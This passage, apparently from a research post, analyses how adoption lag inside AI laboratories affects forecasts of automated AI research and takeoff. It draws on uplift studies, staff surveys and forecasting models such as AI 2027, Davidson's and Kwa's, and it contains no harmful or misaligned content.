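| Middle v, one-year lag | 29% | 50% | 71% | 86% | 94% | 6.1 years |
| Low v, no lag | 50% | 65% | 77% | 86% | 92% | 7.5 years |

In year 3, the laboratory with a lag and the one with a low v have both automated 86% of their research. The laboratory with the lag already has a system that could automate 94%, so it could catch up by changing how it works, while the other needs a better system to automate more.

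Kwa suggests several ways to estimate v, some of which separate it from a lag better than others. Repeated uplift studies measure how much staff gain from AI, so a shrinking lag would look like a high v. Giving older models the tasks that people now give to newer ones would come closer to measuring ability alone.

If the starting value of f comes from staff reports, it already includes any lag, which the model carries forward as a fixed amount of effective compute. In the mid-range run, effective compute grows only about fivefold a year in the early 2030s, because the supply of chips and the number of researchers grow more slowly. A year's lag would then correspond to less effective compute than in 2026, so calibrating to 2026 would put the forecast date for automation in use about seven months too late. In forecasts where progress accelerates, the date would be too early.

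### Whether anyone can measure uplift well enough

One of the AI Futures Model's developers welcomed the use of uplift in place of time horizons, but said that Kwa's model seemed far too confident that 99% automation would come before 2040 and that uplift measurements might not narrow the forecast much. Kwa accepted the first point, saying that the model left out some of the uncertainty in Kwa's overall view.

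Kwa argued that even rough guesses about uplift count against very late dates. If uplift was 1.6 at the start of 2026, AI was automating 37.5% of research. If it was automating at most 20% a year earlier, the log-odds of automation rose by at least 0.88 in that year. If they kept rising at that rate relative to capability, AI would automate 95% of research by the time it reached a time horizon of 14 years. The AI Futures Model's median requirement for automating coding was a time horizon of 125 years. Kwa concluded that AI should reach 95% automation before 2045.

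The developer asked where the 1.6 came from. Kwa had taken it from the AI Futures Project's own website, but the figure there was out of date and should have been 1.8. Changing this one guess from 1.6 to 1.8 makes automation rise about a third faster in Kwa's calculation.

The slope also depends on how much effective compute grew in that year. Kwa's reply used a factor of 45, which would put 1/v at about 4.3, just beyond the slow end of the note's range. With the note's figure of 13, the same rise in automation gives 2.9, almost exactly in the middle of the range. Better uplift data would not be enough to settle the slope, because forecasters would still need to know how fast software is improving.

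The developer replied that there was very little evidence about current uplift or its trend. The developer and Kwa agreed that by the end of 2026, direct measurements of uplift could plausibly be a better basis for forecasts than time horizons, though they may have disagreed about how likely this was. Another commenter objected that replacing one uncertain quantity with another doesn't justify a narrower forecast. Kwa answered that the range for uplift, 1.4 to 2.5, and the AI Futures Project's ranges for time horizons were all educated guesses.

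When the AI Futures Project switched mainly to uplift in August, its forecasters noted that time horizons are still easier to measure.

In July, Kwa had tried to infer uplift from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers spent a share b of their time on coding before AI, and code output has risen by a factor M, then on a Cobb-Douglas model

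researcher uplift = M^b

With M = 8 and b = 0.5, researchers are 2.83 times as productive. This figure changes little if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would have moved much of their time from coding to other work, so AI must have made coding about 23 times faster to produce so much code. They would then be 2.75 times as productive. If code is a very good substitute, researchers would spend nearly all their time on it, so a coding speedup of 4.2 would be enough to produce the extra code. They would then be 3.07 times as productive.

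The quality of the new code matters more. If AI helps less with high-stakes code, the estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. If AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, the estimate falls further, to between 1.84 and 2.08. The 1.83 figure comes from only ten open-source developers, who used much older models. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

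These uncertainties are large compared with a lag of a few months. In the February model, the difference between an uplift of 1.4 and one of 2.5 equals about a year and a half of progress at the early-2026 pace.

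## What measured speedups say about the length of the lag

Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of adoption lag inside an AI laboratory. Researchers and companies have instead published speedups, many of them smaller than AI's benchmark scores would suggest. This may be because people have not yet learned to use the system well, because other work is holding them back, or because the benchmark overstates what the system can do. Only the first of these is adoption lag, and it should fade as the same people keep using the same system.

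### METR's trials with software developers

The most carefully designed evidence comes from outside the laboratories. From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Economics experts had expected them to take 39% less time, and machine learning experts 38% less, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

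The researchers examined 20 features of the trial that might have caused the slowdown, such as the projects' high quality standards and the developers' previous experience with AI tools. The slowdown persisted across their analyses, so they doubted that the trial's design was the main cause. They considered inexperience as an explanation, but the trial did not isolate the effect of inexperience.

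Benchmarks also made AI look more useful than it was. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written software fixes that passed the automatic tests in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, an agent that passes the tests on 60% of tasks does acceptable work on about 30%, and someone has to review the passing fixes to identify the acceptable ones.

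METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Coding uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
| Second trial, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
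| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent ran, which made it hard to record the time spent on each task.

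The first trial had a similar problem. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they had held back important or daunting tasks to avoid having to do them without AI.

Suppose developers hold back a quarter of their work, measured by the time it would take without AI, and AI makes the rest 4% shorter. If AI does the held-back work ten times faster, the true uplift is 1.34, not the 1.04 measured on the rest. If AI did the held-back work instantly, uplift would still be only 1.39. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the second trial, estimated a 20% speedup using assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, compared with about 6% overall in METR's data.

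The original developers did much better in the second trial, but they had both better tools and more practice, so the result does not show how long adoption took. To separate the two effects, METR would have had to give them the early-2025 tools again, so that any improvement would have come from practice.

### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic's surveys cover the people whose speed matters most to the forecasts, but they record opinions rather than how long work took. AI Futures Project used the first two figures below to estimate how fast coding uplift is growing. The third is from Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

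| Date | Respondents | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Staff chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | 1.25 (median) |
| April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview | Staff in an internal survey | 4 (geometric mean) |
| November 2026, with internal models | Staff reporting informally | About 12 |

The first two figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic chose heavy users of Claude Code, its coding agent, for the September sample. These users probably gained more than their colleagues, in which case typical uplift was below 1.25 and has grown even faster than it appears. The type of average also matters. *wunan's Shortform* cites another Anthropic survey in which power users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3.

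At face value, the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubled about every two months between September and April, then about every 3.7 months until November. Growth would slow like this if staff were at first catching up with abilities that AI already had, but the change in respondents could also produce this pattern.

The staff's figures may also be too high. METR (2026) criticised the small sample, coarse answer options and framing of Anthropic's February survey on model use, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The AI Futures Project considered the survey's uplift of 4 for coding alongside Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for all research labour.

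In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* sketched how fast progress would have to be for Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI to come true. Engineers would be 1.8 times as fast in March 2026 and almost three times as fast in June. The author thought this schedule very unlikely, but the reported fourfold speedup in April is ahead of it.

Failure to use AI doesn't fully explain the low uplift in 2025. Redwood Research notes that AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed when they reported being only 20% to 40% faster. Unless they were using it badly, this suggests that the rest of their work was the bottleneck, or that the code needed a lot of checking. Redwood's schedule still includes some adoption lag, since part of the rise to 1.8 comes from engineers learning to avoid the problems that had slowed them down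 and from the company spreading those methods.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold rise in its engineers' code output "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Even so, the increase is hard to explain if other work sets a strict limit on output. In a discussion of Kwa's argument about this figure, one commenter noted that if coding took half of people's time and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, output could at most double. An eightfold increase means that people do less other work per line, or that much of the code has little value. Another commenter described the second possibility, in which coding agents let a team test more product ideas but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

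### Mythos Preview and the rise to 26%

Mythos Preview provides one measurement of the gap between internal and public access. It was deployed internally in February 2026 and announced six weeks later, in April. That gap of about 1.4 months is close to Lifland and Jurkovic's median estimate of 1.2 months. The gap was longer for everyone outside the small group of partners.

By these dates, staff had at most six weeks to learn to use the model before they reported an uplift of 4, assuming they answered the survey by the day of the announcement. Either a large part of the benefit came within those six weeks, or the staff overestimated it. They may not have reached the full benefit by then.

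Anthropic asked staff more directly about adoption in another question, which METR (2026) describes in a July note. Of 18 respondents, 4 thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its *scaffolding*, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. In effect, they predicted an adoption lag of up to three months for that job. The other 14 did not expect three months to be enough, perhaps because they thought the model needed more time or lacked the ability altogether.

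In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of AI research and development work across the company in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

If Mythos Preview was the first model able to lead this work, Anthropic took at most about six months to hand the work over to it. The lag was shorter if only a later model could lead the work, and longer if an earlier model could have led it.

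The rise from 1% to 26% was faster than ordinary improvement would produce in Kwa's February model. It adds about 3.5 to the log-odds of automation, while half a year of progress at the early-2026 pace adds only about 0.9, even at the fastest automation velocity in Kwa's range. Doubling the growth rate of effective compute would raise this to 1.7, about half of the observed change. A shrinking adoption lag could explain the rest. So could the definition of a project led by Claude, because raters would count the whole project once Claude's share rose from a little less than half to a little more.

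By Amdahl's law, automating 26% of the work while everything else stays the same gives a speedup of only 1.35 times. Staff can gain more than that because Claude also helps with work that people lead. The 26% figure is therefore consistent with their higher estimates but doesn't confirm them.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before, far less than the 12-fold speedup that staff may report in their own work. The AI Futures Project based its November forecasts on this report. METR spent 11 weeks at the company and interviewed about 15 employees, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

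Cotra shows that computing power could account for this difference without any adoption lag. For models to improve twice as fast, software has to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, software progress speeds up by only the square root of the increase in labour, so researchers have to become four to nine times as productive. Sustaining the faster pace requires even more productivity, because researchers use up the easy improvements sooner. Cotra roughly estimates the required uplift at 10, close to the 12 that staff report.

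The match is less exact than it looks, because the models METR tested came from research done some time earlier, when uplift was lower. METR's estimates imply an AI-driven speedup of 1.7. If software accounts for half of progress, Cotra's square-root rule converts this to an uplift of about 5.8. If staff uplift grew steadily from 4 in April to 12 in November, it would have passed 5.8 in late June and reached 10, Cotra's figure after allowing for diminishing returns, in early October.

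On these numbers, faster research takes 1 to 4.5 months to lead to better models. Training delay would account for most of this, since the staff's reports already reflect how well they use AI. If staff overestimate their uplift, the true delay is shorter.

The same rule suggests that AI did not start the acceleration. An uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 would have made software improve only about 12% faster and overall progress only 6% faster, yet METR dates the acceleration to October. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

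*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, suggests one such factor. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have gained from the same technique later. That would explain the initial change better than it would explain continued acceleration in 2026, which METR attributes mainly to AI.

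Outsiders could easily have missed the later acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models' scores alone fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after. Internal models' scores rule this out, but dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before fits the data quite well. dprkay also expects a fairly long delay between a model becoming available and its effect on later models. If so, the scores up to October would reflect only part of Mythos Preview's effect on research.

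*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Limited computing power might still be expected to become a tighter bottleneck if AI made researchers faster mainly by writing code. Each increase in uplift may also have less than its full effect, since Cotra's calculation already assumes that experiments limit progress.

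### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The acceleration in OpenAI's data is much larger. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its *loss* measures how bad its predictions are. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on company code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026, and since February it has fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

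The sevenfold figure measures how fast the models improved. It does not measure the research speedup, because it does not separate out the effect of AI assistance. Cotra and Denain discuss how to interpret the change and what further data would help.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that ordinary human research could explain much of it. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could also use computing power that it had been unable to put into larger runs. gw criticises METR for leaving this explanation out.

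A rough calculation suggests that the backlog of delayed research could account for more than half of the fall in loss between Spud and OpenAI's Astra 6.2. By gw's estimate, five or six months separate the two models, and at the new rate loss falls by about 0.07 in that time. Two years of progress at the old rate would lower loss by 0.044. The true share may be smaller, because some of the delayed research probably reached earlier models.

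If gw is right, some findings took up to two years to get into a successful training run, far longer than Forethought's three-month estimate of training delay. A forecaster who saw only the sudden improvement in 2026 might attribute it to AI, even though people had made many of the discoveries before AI could help much.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and noted that loss leaves out what models learn in reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches them to solve problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note on why the trend in OpenAI's loss changed sharply when the trends in two broader capability indices did not. METR suggests that models differ in how well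 they use additional output, such as longer reasoning.

A forecaster who treated loss as a measure of ability would therefore expect too large a gain in research. When that gain didn't appear, OpenAI would seem to have been slow to adopt its models, even if staff were already getting everything they could from them.

### How AI 2027's predictions have turned out

AI 2027 made dated predictions about both capability and uplift, so we can check whether uplift is arriving later than the capability that should produce it. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project found that overall progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At that pace, progress fell 1.6 to 4.8 months behind the scenario in the 16 months after publication.

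Uplift, the speedup AI gives researchers, was further behind predictions than any other measure of AI progress. Adoption lag would produce this pattern, since AI would reach the predicted ability on time and researchers would speed up later. But part of the shortfall came from the project's lower estimate of the starting uplift.

A lower starting point can make growth look slow even when it is as fast as predicted. Suppose the scenario had AI adding 20% to the speed of research at the start, with this gain doubling every eight months. After 16 months, AI would add 80%. If AI really added only 10% at the start and the gain doubled at the same rate, it would add 40% after 16 months, a level the scenario reached after eight. Progress would appear to be half as fast as predicted. Adoption lag might be one reason for the low starting value, but the growth since then would not show that the lag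 was getting longer.

Halstead suggests that uplift is also low because an AI may have the technical skill for a task but lack the judgement or alignment that would let people rely on its work. Halstead thinks this problem has already reduced uplift and could become the main bottleneck to automating coding if judgement and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill. Staff might learn with practice to catch more of the AI's mistakes, but they would need a more trustworthy model before they could stop checking for them.

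## What lags of months and of years do to the forecasts

None of the forecasting models has a parameter for adoption lag in AI research, but most contain part of the lag in another form:

| Model | Measure of capability | How it becomes a speedup | Explicit delays | Where adoption lag is hidden | Most influential inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Effective compute | Share of research tasks automated | None for adoption | "Readily" allows up to a year of preparation | Training compute for AGI, then the gap from 20% to 100% of tasks |
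| GATE | Effective compute | Automation raises output, which pays for research | None for adoption | Research speeds up only when spending rises | Compute for AGI, size of the gap, returns to research |
| AI 2027, superhuman coder | RE-Bench score or time horizon | Speedup rises from its starting value to 5.5 or 8.5 | Internal-public gap, subtracted | Starting speedup reflects actual use | Size of the gaps after RE-Bench, growth of time horizons |
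| AI 2027, takeoff | Milestones | Human-only time divided by 5 to 2,000 | None | Speedups assume the AI is already integrated | Human-only times |
| Forethought | Software efficiency | Initial speedup, then r | Retraining, in one variant | Starts after full deployment | Initial speedup, r, distance to the limits of software |
| AI Futures Model | Effective compute, set mainly from coding uplift | Coding labour and research taste | Training runs | Measured uplift reflects actual use | Current uplift, or the growth of time horizons |
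| Kwa's model | Effective compute | Labour rises by 1/(1 − f) | None | Starting automation fraction, if it comes from staff reports | Automation velocity, difficulty of new improvements |

The entries in the last column are based on different kinds of evidence. Davidson varied each input of the Full Takeoff Model while holding the others fixed, then ranked the inputs by their effect on the length of takeoff. The entry for AI 2027's takeoff forecast reflects only how wide the forecasters' ranges are. GATE's results also depend on a default limit that users may overlook, which lets software become at most 10,000 times as efficient as today's. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider that limit far too low, and Davidson's default is a trillion times.

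### What has been published

The models' developers do not appear to have published a run with an adoption lag. Davidson came closest by adjusting the results by hand. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, he lengthened takeoff by about 30% to cover delays in deploying AI in AI research, the time people need to move to other tasks, and work the model leaves out, such as gathering data. He also raised the chance of a sudden jump in capability. Together, these changes moved the median for automating software and hardware research from 4.3 years to 5. They do not cover deliberate delays of more than six months out of caution.

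Davidson's report also covers the extreme case in which only human investment drives progress. With best-guess inputs, takeoff then lasts about 12 years, compared with about five when AI helps with research and the wider economy. Takeoff would therefore last roughly 12 years if developers built each AI system but nobody ever used it.

Outside these models, a run with an explicit delay does exist. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a growth equation for AI software after full automation. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, add a deployment delay to it:

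rate of change of A = c × A(t)^(1 − β) × (k × A(t − D))^λ

A is the quality of the software, t is time and D is the delay. λ sets how much extra research labour helps, β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and c and k are constants. AI systems that are D months old do all the research. The difficulty of finding the next idea depends on the current software, so a laboratory with a long delay has to solve current problems with much older AI.

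Li and colleagues use Chan and colleagues' central estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that software initially doubles every 4.5 months. Without a delay, A reaches infinity after 16.65 months, but any fixed delay prevents this. For example, in any three-month period, a laboratory with a three-month delay can use only AI that existed before the period began, so its progress in that period is finite.

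Growth is still extremely fast. With a three-month delay, the doubling time of the logarithm of A starts out longer but approaches 6.4 months in the long run. In a separate calculation with the same values, software takes roughly nine to eleven months to go from a thousandfold to a millionfold improvement. Li and colleagues offer these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

Infinity is a poor milestone for a real laboratory. The next table gives the months needed to reach finite ones. The figures come from a separate calculation with the same equation and values:

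| Milestone | No delay | Three-month delay, software constant beforehand | Three-month delay, already part of the starting pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software 10 times better | 10 | 16 | 11 |
| Software 100 times better | 14 | 26 | 19 |
| Software 1,000 times better | 16 | 33 | 24 |
| Progress 10 times as fast as at the start | 15 | 49 | 36 |

In the middle column, as in the graph by Li and colleagues, software does not improve during the three months before the start, so the laboratory gets no better AI until the fourth month. In the last column, software was already improving steadily with the delay in place, and the constant c is larger so that the starting pace is the same. The last column describes the situation of a forecaster who calibrates a model to recent progress. Calibration removes much of the slowdown, but the delay still adds eight months to the time needed for a thousandfold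 improvement because it takes up a growing share of each round of progress.

Chan and colleagues estimate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if no other bottleneck appeared. That estimate is sensitive to delay. They write that a company can use improved AI systems for further research almost immediately, but they list slow processes such as training runs among the possible obstacles. They say there is no direct evidence of how much these would slow progress.

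### A formula for one lag

AI 2027's takeoff forecast makes it possible to add a lag with very little mathematics. Each step has a human-only time P, the number of years people would need without the newest AI. Suppose that when a new system arrives, the laboratory keeps its old research speedup for a lag of L years and then jumps to the new one. During the lag it completes (old speedup × L) years' worth of work. It does the rest at the new speedup, so

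time for the step = L + (P − old speedup × L)/new speedup

If the lag is long enough, the laboratory finishes the whole step with its old AI, so the step never takes more than P/(old speedup).

The formula also gives the cost of a slightly longer lag. Each extra month of lag lengthens the step by

1 − (old speedup/new speedup) months

A one-month lag always delays research by less than a month, because the laboratory keeps working in the meantime. The delay is half a month if the new system doubles the speedup, and 27 days if it multiplies the speedup by ten.

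The following table applies the formula to Kokotajlo and Lifland's median human-only times of 4, 19 and 95 years and their speedups of 5, 25 and 250. It assumes that research is already twice as fast as without AI when the superhuman coder arrives. This is a new calculation and not one of AI 2027's results. All times are in years:

| Adoption lag | Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | Total |
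|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 1.9 |
| 3 months at each step | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 2.5 |
| 1 year at each step | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.28 | 4.2 |
| 2 years at each step | 2.00 | 2.36 | 2.18 | 6.5 |
| 1 year, then 3 months, then half a month | 1.40 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 2.8 |

With a one-year lag, the first step takes 1.4 years. In the first year, the laboratory still works at its old speedup of 2 and does two of the four years' worth of work. It does the remaining two years' worth in 0.4 years, at a speedup of 5.

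With a two-year lag, the laboratory completes the first step just as it finishes adopting the superhuman coder, so the coder does not help build its successor. A longer lag would not lengthen this step further, but the laboratory would begin the next step with a speedup of 2 instead of 5, which the table does not account for.

### Why the total without a lag is so long

The first row gives 1.9 years, although AI 2027's median for the same period is about one year. The figures differ because the table assumes that research stays five times as fast until the superhuman AI researcher arrives, then jumps to 25 times. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, the speedup climbs continuously from 5 to 25 as the work advances, because the laboratory keeps getting better systems between milestones. The table is therefore better for comparing lags than for predicting the date of superintelligence.

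The lag is no less important when the speedup rises smoothly. If the calculation uses Kokotajlo and Lifland's rising speedup, but the laboratory always works with AI that is three months old, the time from superhuman coder to superintelligence grows from about 10 months to about 22. With AI that is a year old, it grows to about 44 months. Both results assume, as in the table, that the laboratory's speedup stays at 2 until it has adopted the superhuman coder.

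When AI improves continuously, the three-month lag adds 12 months to the forecast, compared with seven in the version with jumps. With jumps, the laboratory catches up completely after each lag and then has nothing new to adopt until the next milestone. With continuous improvement, the laboratory never catches up, and the AI it uses falls further behind its best AI as progress accelerates.

### Where the lag costs most

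In the table, each month of lag adds 0.6 months to the first step, 0.8 to the second and 0.9 to the third. The first new system multiplies the speedup by 2.5, the second by 5 and the third by 10, so a laboratory loses more time when it is slow to adopt the later systems. Because the later steps are also shorter to begin with, a three-month lag lengthens the first step by about a fifth and the last by three fifths.

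The lag also recurs, because the laboratory has to adopt three new systems on the way to superintelligence. Adding three months to AI 2027's date for it would allow for only one lag. The three delays add up to 2.3 months for every month of lag, so a one-year lag at each step delays superintelligence by 2.3 years.

If the human-only times are much shorter than the medians, the lag adds fewer months but makes up a larger share of the total. At the low end of Kokotajlo and Lifland's ranges, the three steps would take people 1.5, 2.3 and 2.4 years. The laboratory would finish all three in about five months without a lag, and in about ten months with a three-month lag at each step. With the lag, it would reach superintelligence about five weeks into the last step, long before it had adopted the superintelligent AI researcher.

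Even a short lag therefore matters to someone worried about a very fast takeoff, but it hardly matters to someone who expects takeoff to last a decade because the remaining problems are hard.

### The first milestone and the length of takeoff

A lag adds less delay in the period before the superhuman coder arrives, and the same kind of calculation shows how much less. It uses Lifland and Jurkovic's inputs for the superhuman coder, with Lifland's median gaps, a speedup rising from 1.17 to 8.5 and the interpolation Lifland intended. For simplicity, it leaves out the slowdown in investment that they assume from 2029. Under these assumptions and without a lag, the laboratory takes 26 months to go from saturating RE-Bench to a superhuman coder.

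| Adoption lag | Delay to the superhuman coder | Extra time from superhuman coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 to 3 months | 7 to 12 months |
| 1 year | 3 to 9 months | 28 to 34 months |

In the middle column, the lower figures apply if the starting speedup of 1.17 already reflects the lag, as it would if it came from lab staff's experience. The higher figures apply if 1.17 measures what AI could do with immediate adoption. In the last column, the lower figures come from the version with jumps and the higher ones from the version with a smooth rise.

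In both rows, the lag affects the length of takeoff more than its start date. For most of the 26 months, AI makes research less than twice as fast, so a laboratory gets only a little more help from its newest system than from an older one. Even a laboratory that never adopted AI would lose only about 17 months in this calculation. It would lose more if the calculation included the slowdown from 2029, and removing AI's help from the original forecast delayed the superhuman coder by four years. In Kwa's model, METR's simpler alternative, a one-year lag likewise adds less than two months to the wait for a system that can automate 99% of research.

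Davidson's model has to be read differently because its takeoff starts when AI can do 20% of tasks and ends with AGI, so anything that lengthens takeoff also postpones AGI. In Davidson's comparison with Cotra's older forecast, help from AI systems that fall short of AGI brings AGI forward by about six years. A lag can cancel at most that speedup, so it can delay AGI by no more than about six years.

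Research should become five times as fast at the forecast date of the superhuman coder, plus the delay in the coder's arrival, plus the full lag.

A forecast that starts in late 2026 probably begins after much of the period in which lags have little effect. METR's estimate for Anthropic implies a research speedup of about 2.4 if software accounts for half of AI progress. In Lifland's inputs, the speedup reaches that level a little over halfway through the gaps between RE-Bench and the superhuman coder, and it rises steeply afterwards. A three-month lag in 2027 would therefore affect the forecast more than the same lag in 2025.

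### If the lag shrinks

All but one row in the AI 2027 table use the same lag at every step. If the lag instead shrinks from a year to three months and then to half a month, takeoff lasts 2.8 years rather than 4.2. About 70% of the remaining delay comes from the superhuman coder, the last system that people have to adopt largely by themselves.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) works out how quickly such delays would have to shrink for progress to approach infinity on a particular date. He calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the *generation time*. It includes everything between one system and the better system it helps to build, including adoption lag and training.

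If the generation time stays fixed, or never falls below some minimum, only finitely many generations can occur before any given date, so AI capability stays finite however large the finite improvement per generation. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, starting at two years, infinitely many fit into four years. But generation times can also shrink too slowly for this to happen. If they are one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time has no limit, so AI capability still never becomes infinite in finite time.

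Ord considers it highly unlikely that a laboratory could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. He expects accelerating progress to change character once that time stops falling. The minimum generation time depends on the kind of improvement. A laboratory can change the software around a model much faster than it can train a new model, and new chips take longer still.

A minimum lag hardly affects a forecast with three steps. If the last lag in the table were a month instead of half a month, takeoff would be about two weeks longer. A minimum matters far more when AI software doubles dozens of times within a year, as in Forethought's faster simulations. Retraining time raises the same problem there. Ord also warns against inferring a shorter loop from a shorter capability doubling time. Capability can double faster because each generation improves more, even if generations take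 as long as before.

### If chips keep improving and staff adopt gradually

AI 2027's takeoff forecast holds computing power fixed. If computing power keeps growing, the laboratory makes some progress that does not depend on adopting new AI. If this growth adds as much progress each year as human researchers alone would make in software, as Lifland and Jurkovic assume for 2024, every speedup in the formula rises by 1. Takeoff then lasts 1.8 years without a lag and 3.9 years with a one-year lag at each step. The lag adds 2.2 years instead of 2.3, so ordinary growth in computing power barely changes the delay it causes.

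Growth in the supply of chips could make more difference over longer periods. A laboratory that took two years to adopt each system would also gain two years of new chips for its experiments, and AI might by then be helping to design and manufacture them. Lifland shortens the takeoff in the AI Futures Model to allow for this, and Halstead thinks that including it would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely, according to the AI Futures Project. The table's figure of 6.5 years for a two-year lag is therefore probably too high, even for a laboratory that slow.

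The results depend most on the assumption that the laboratory gets no benefit from a new system until the lag is over. In practice, some researchers start using a system on the first day, beginning with easy tasks. If the speedup rises in a straight line over the lag, its average is halfway between the old and new speedups, and the laboratory loses half as much progress to the lag. With a three-month lag at each step, takeoff then lasts 2.2 years instead of 2.5. With a one-year lag, it lasts 3.1 years instead of 4.2, and superintelligence arrives ten months into the last step, before the laboratory has finished adopting the superintelligent AI researcher.

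The few observations from inside laboratories suggest the early gains are large. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold coding uplift within six weeks of getting Mythos Preview. If most of the benefit usually comes that quickly, a forecaster should use a lag of weeks in the formula, even if the company goes on reorganising its work for a year. The lag would hold back research more if the slowest tasks to hand over were also the most valuable, such as deciding which experiments deserve most of the computing power. The laboratory would then be using many new tools early on, but the speedup would barely change until near the end of the lag.
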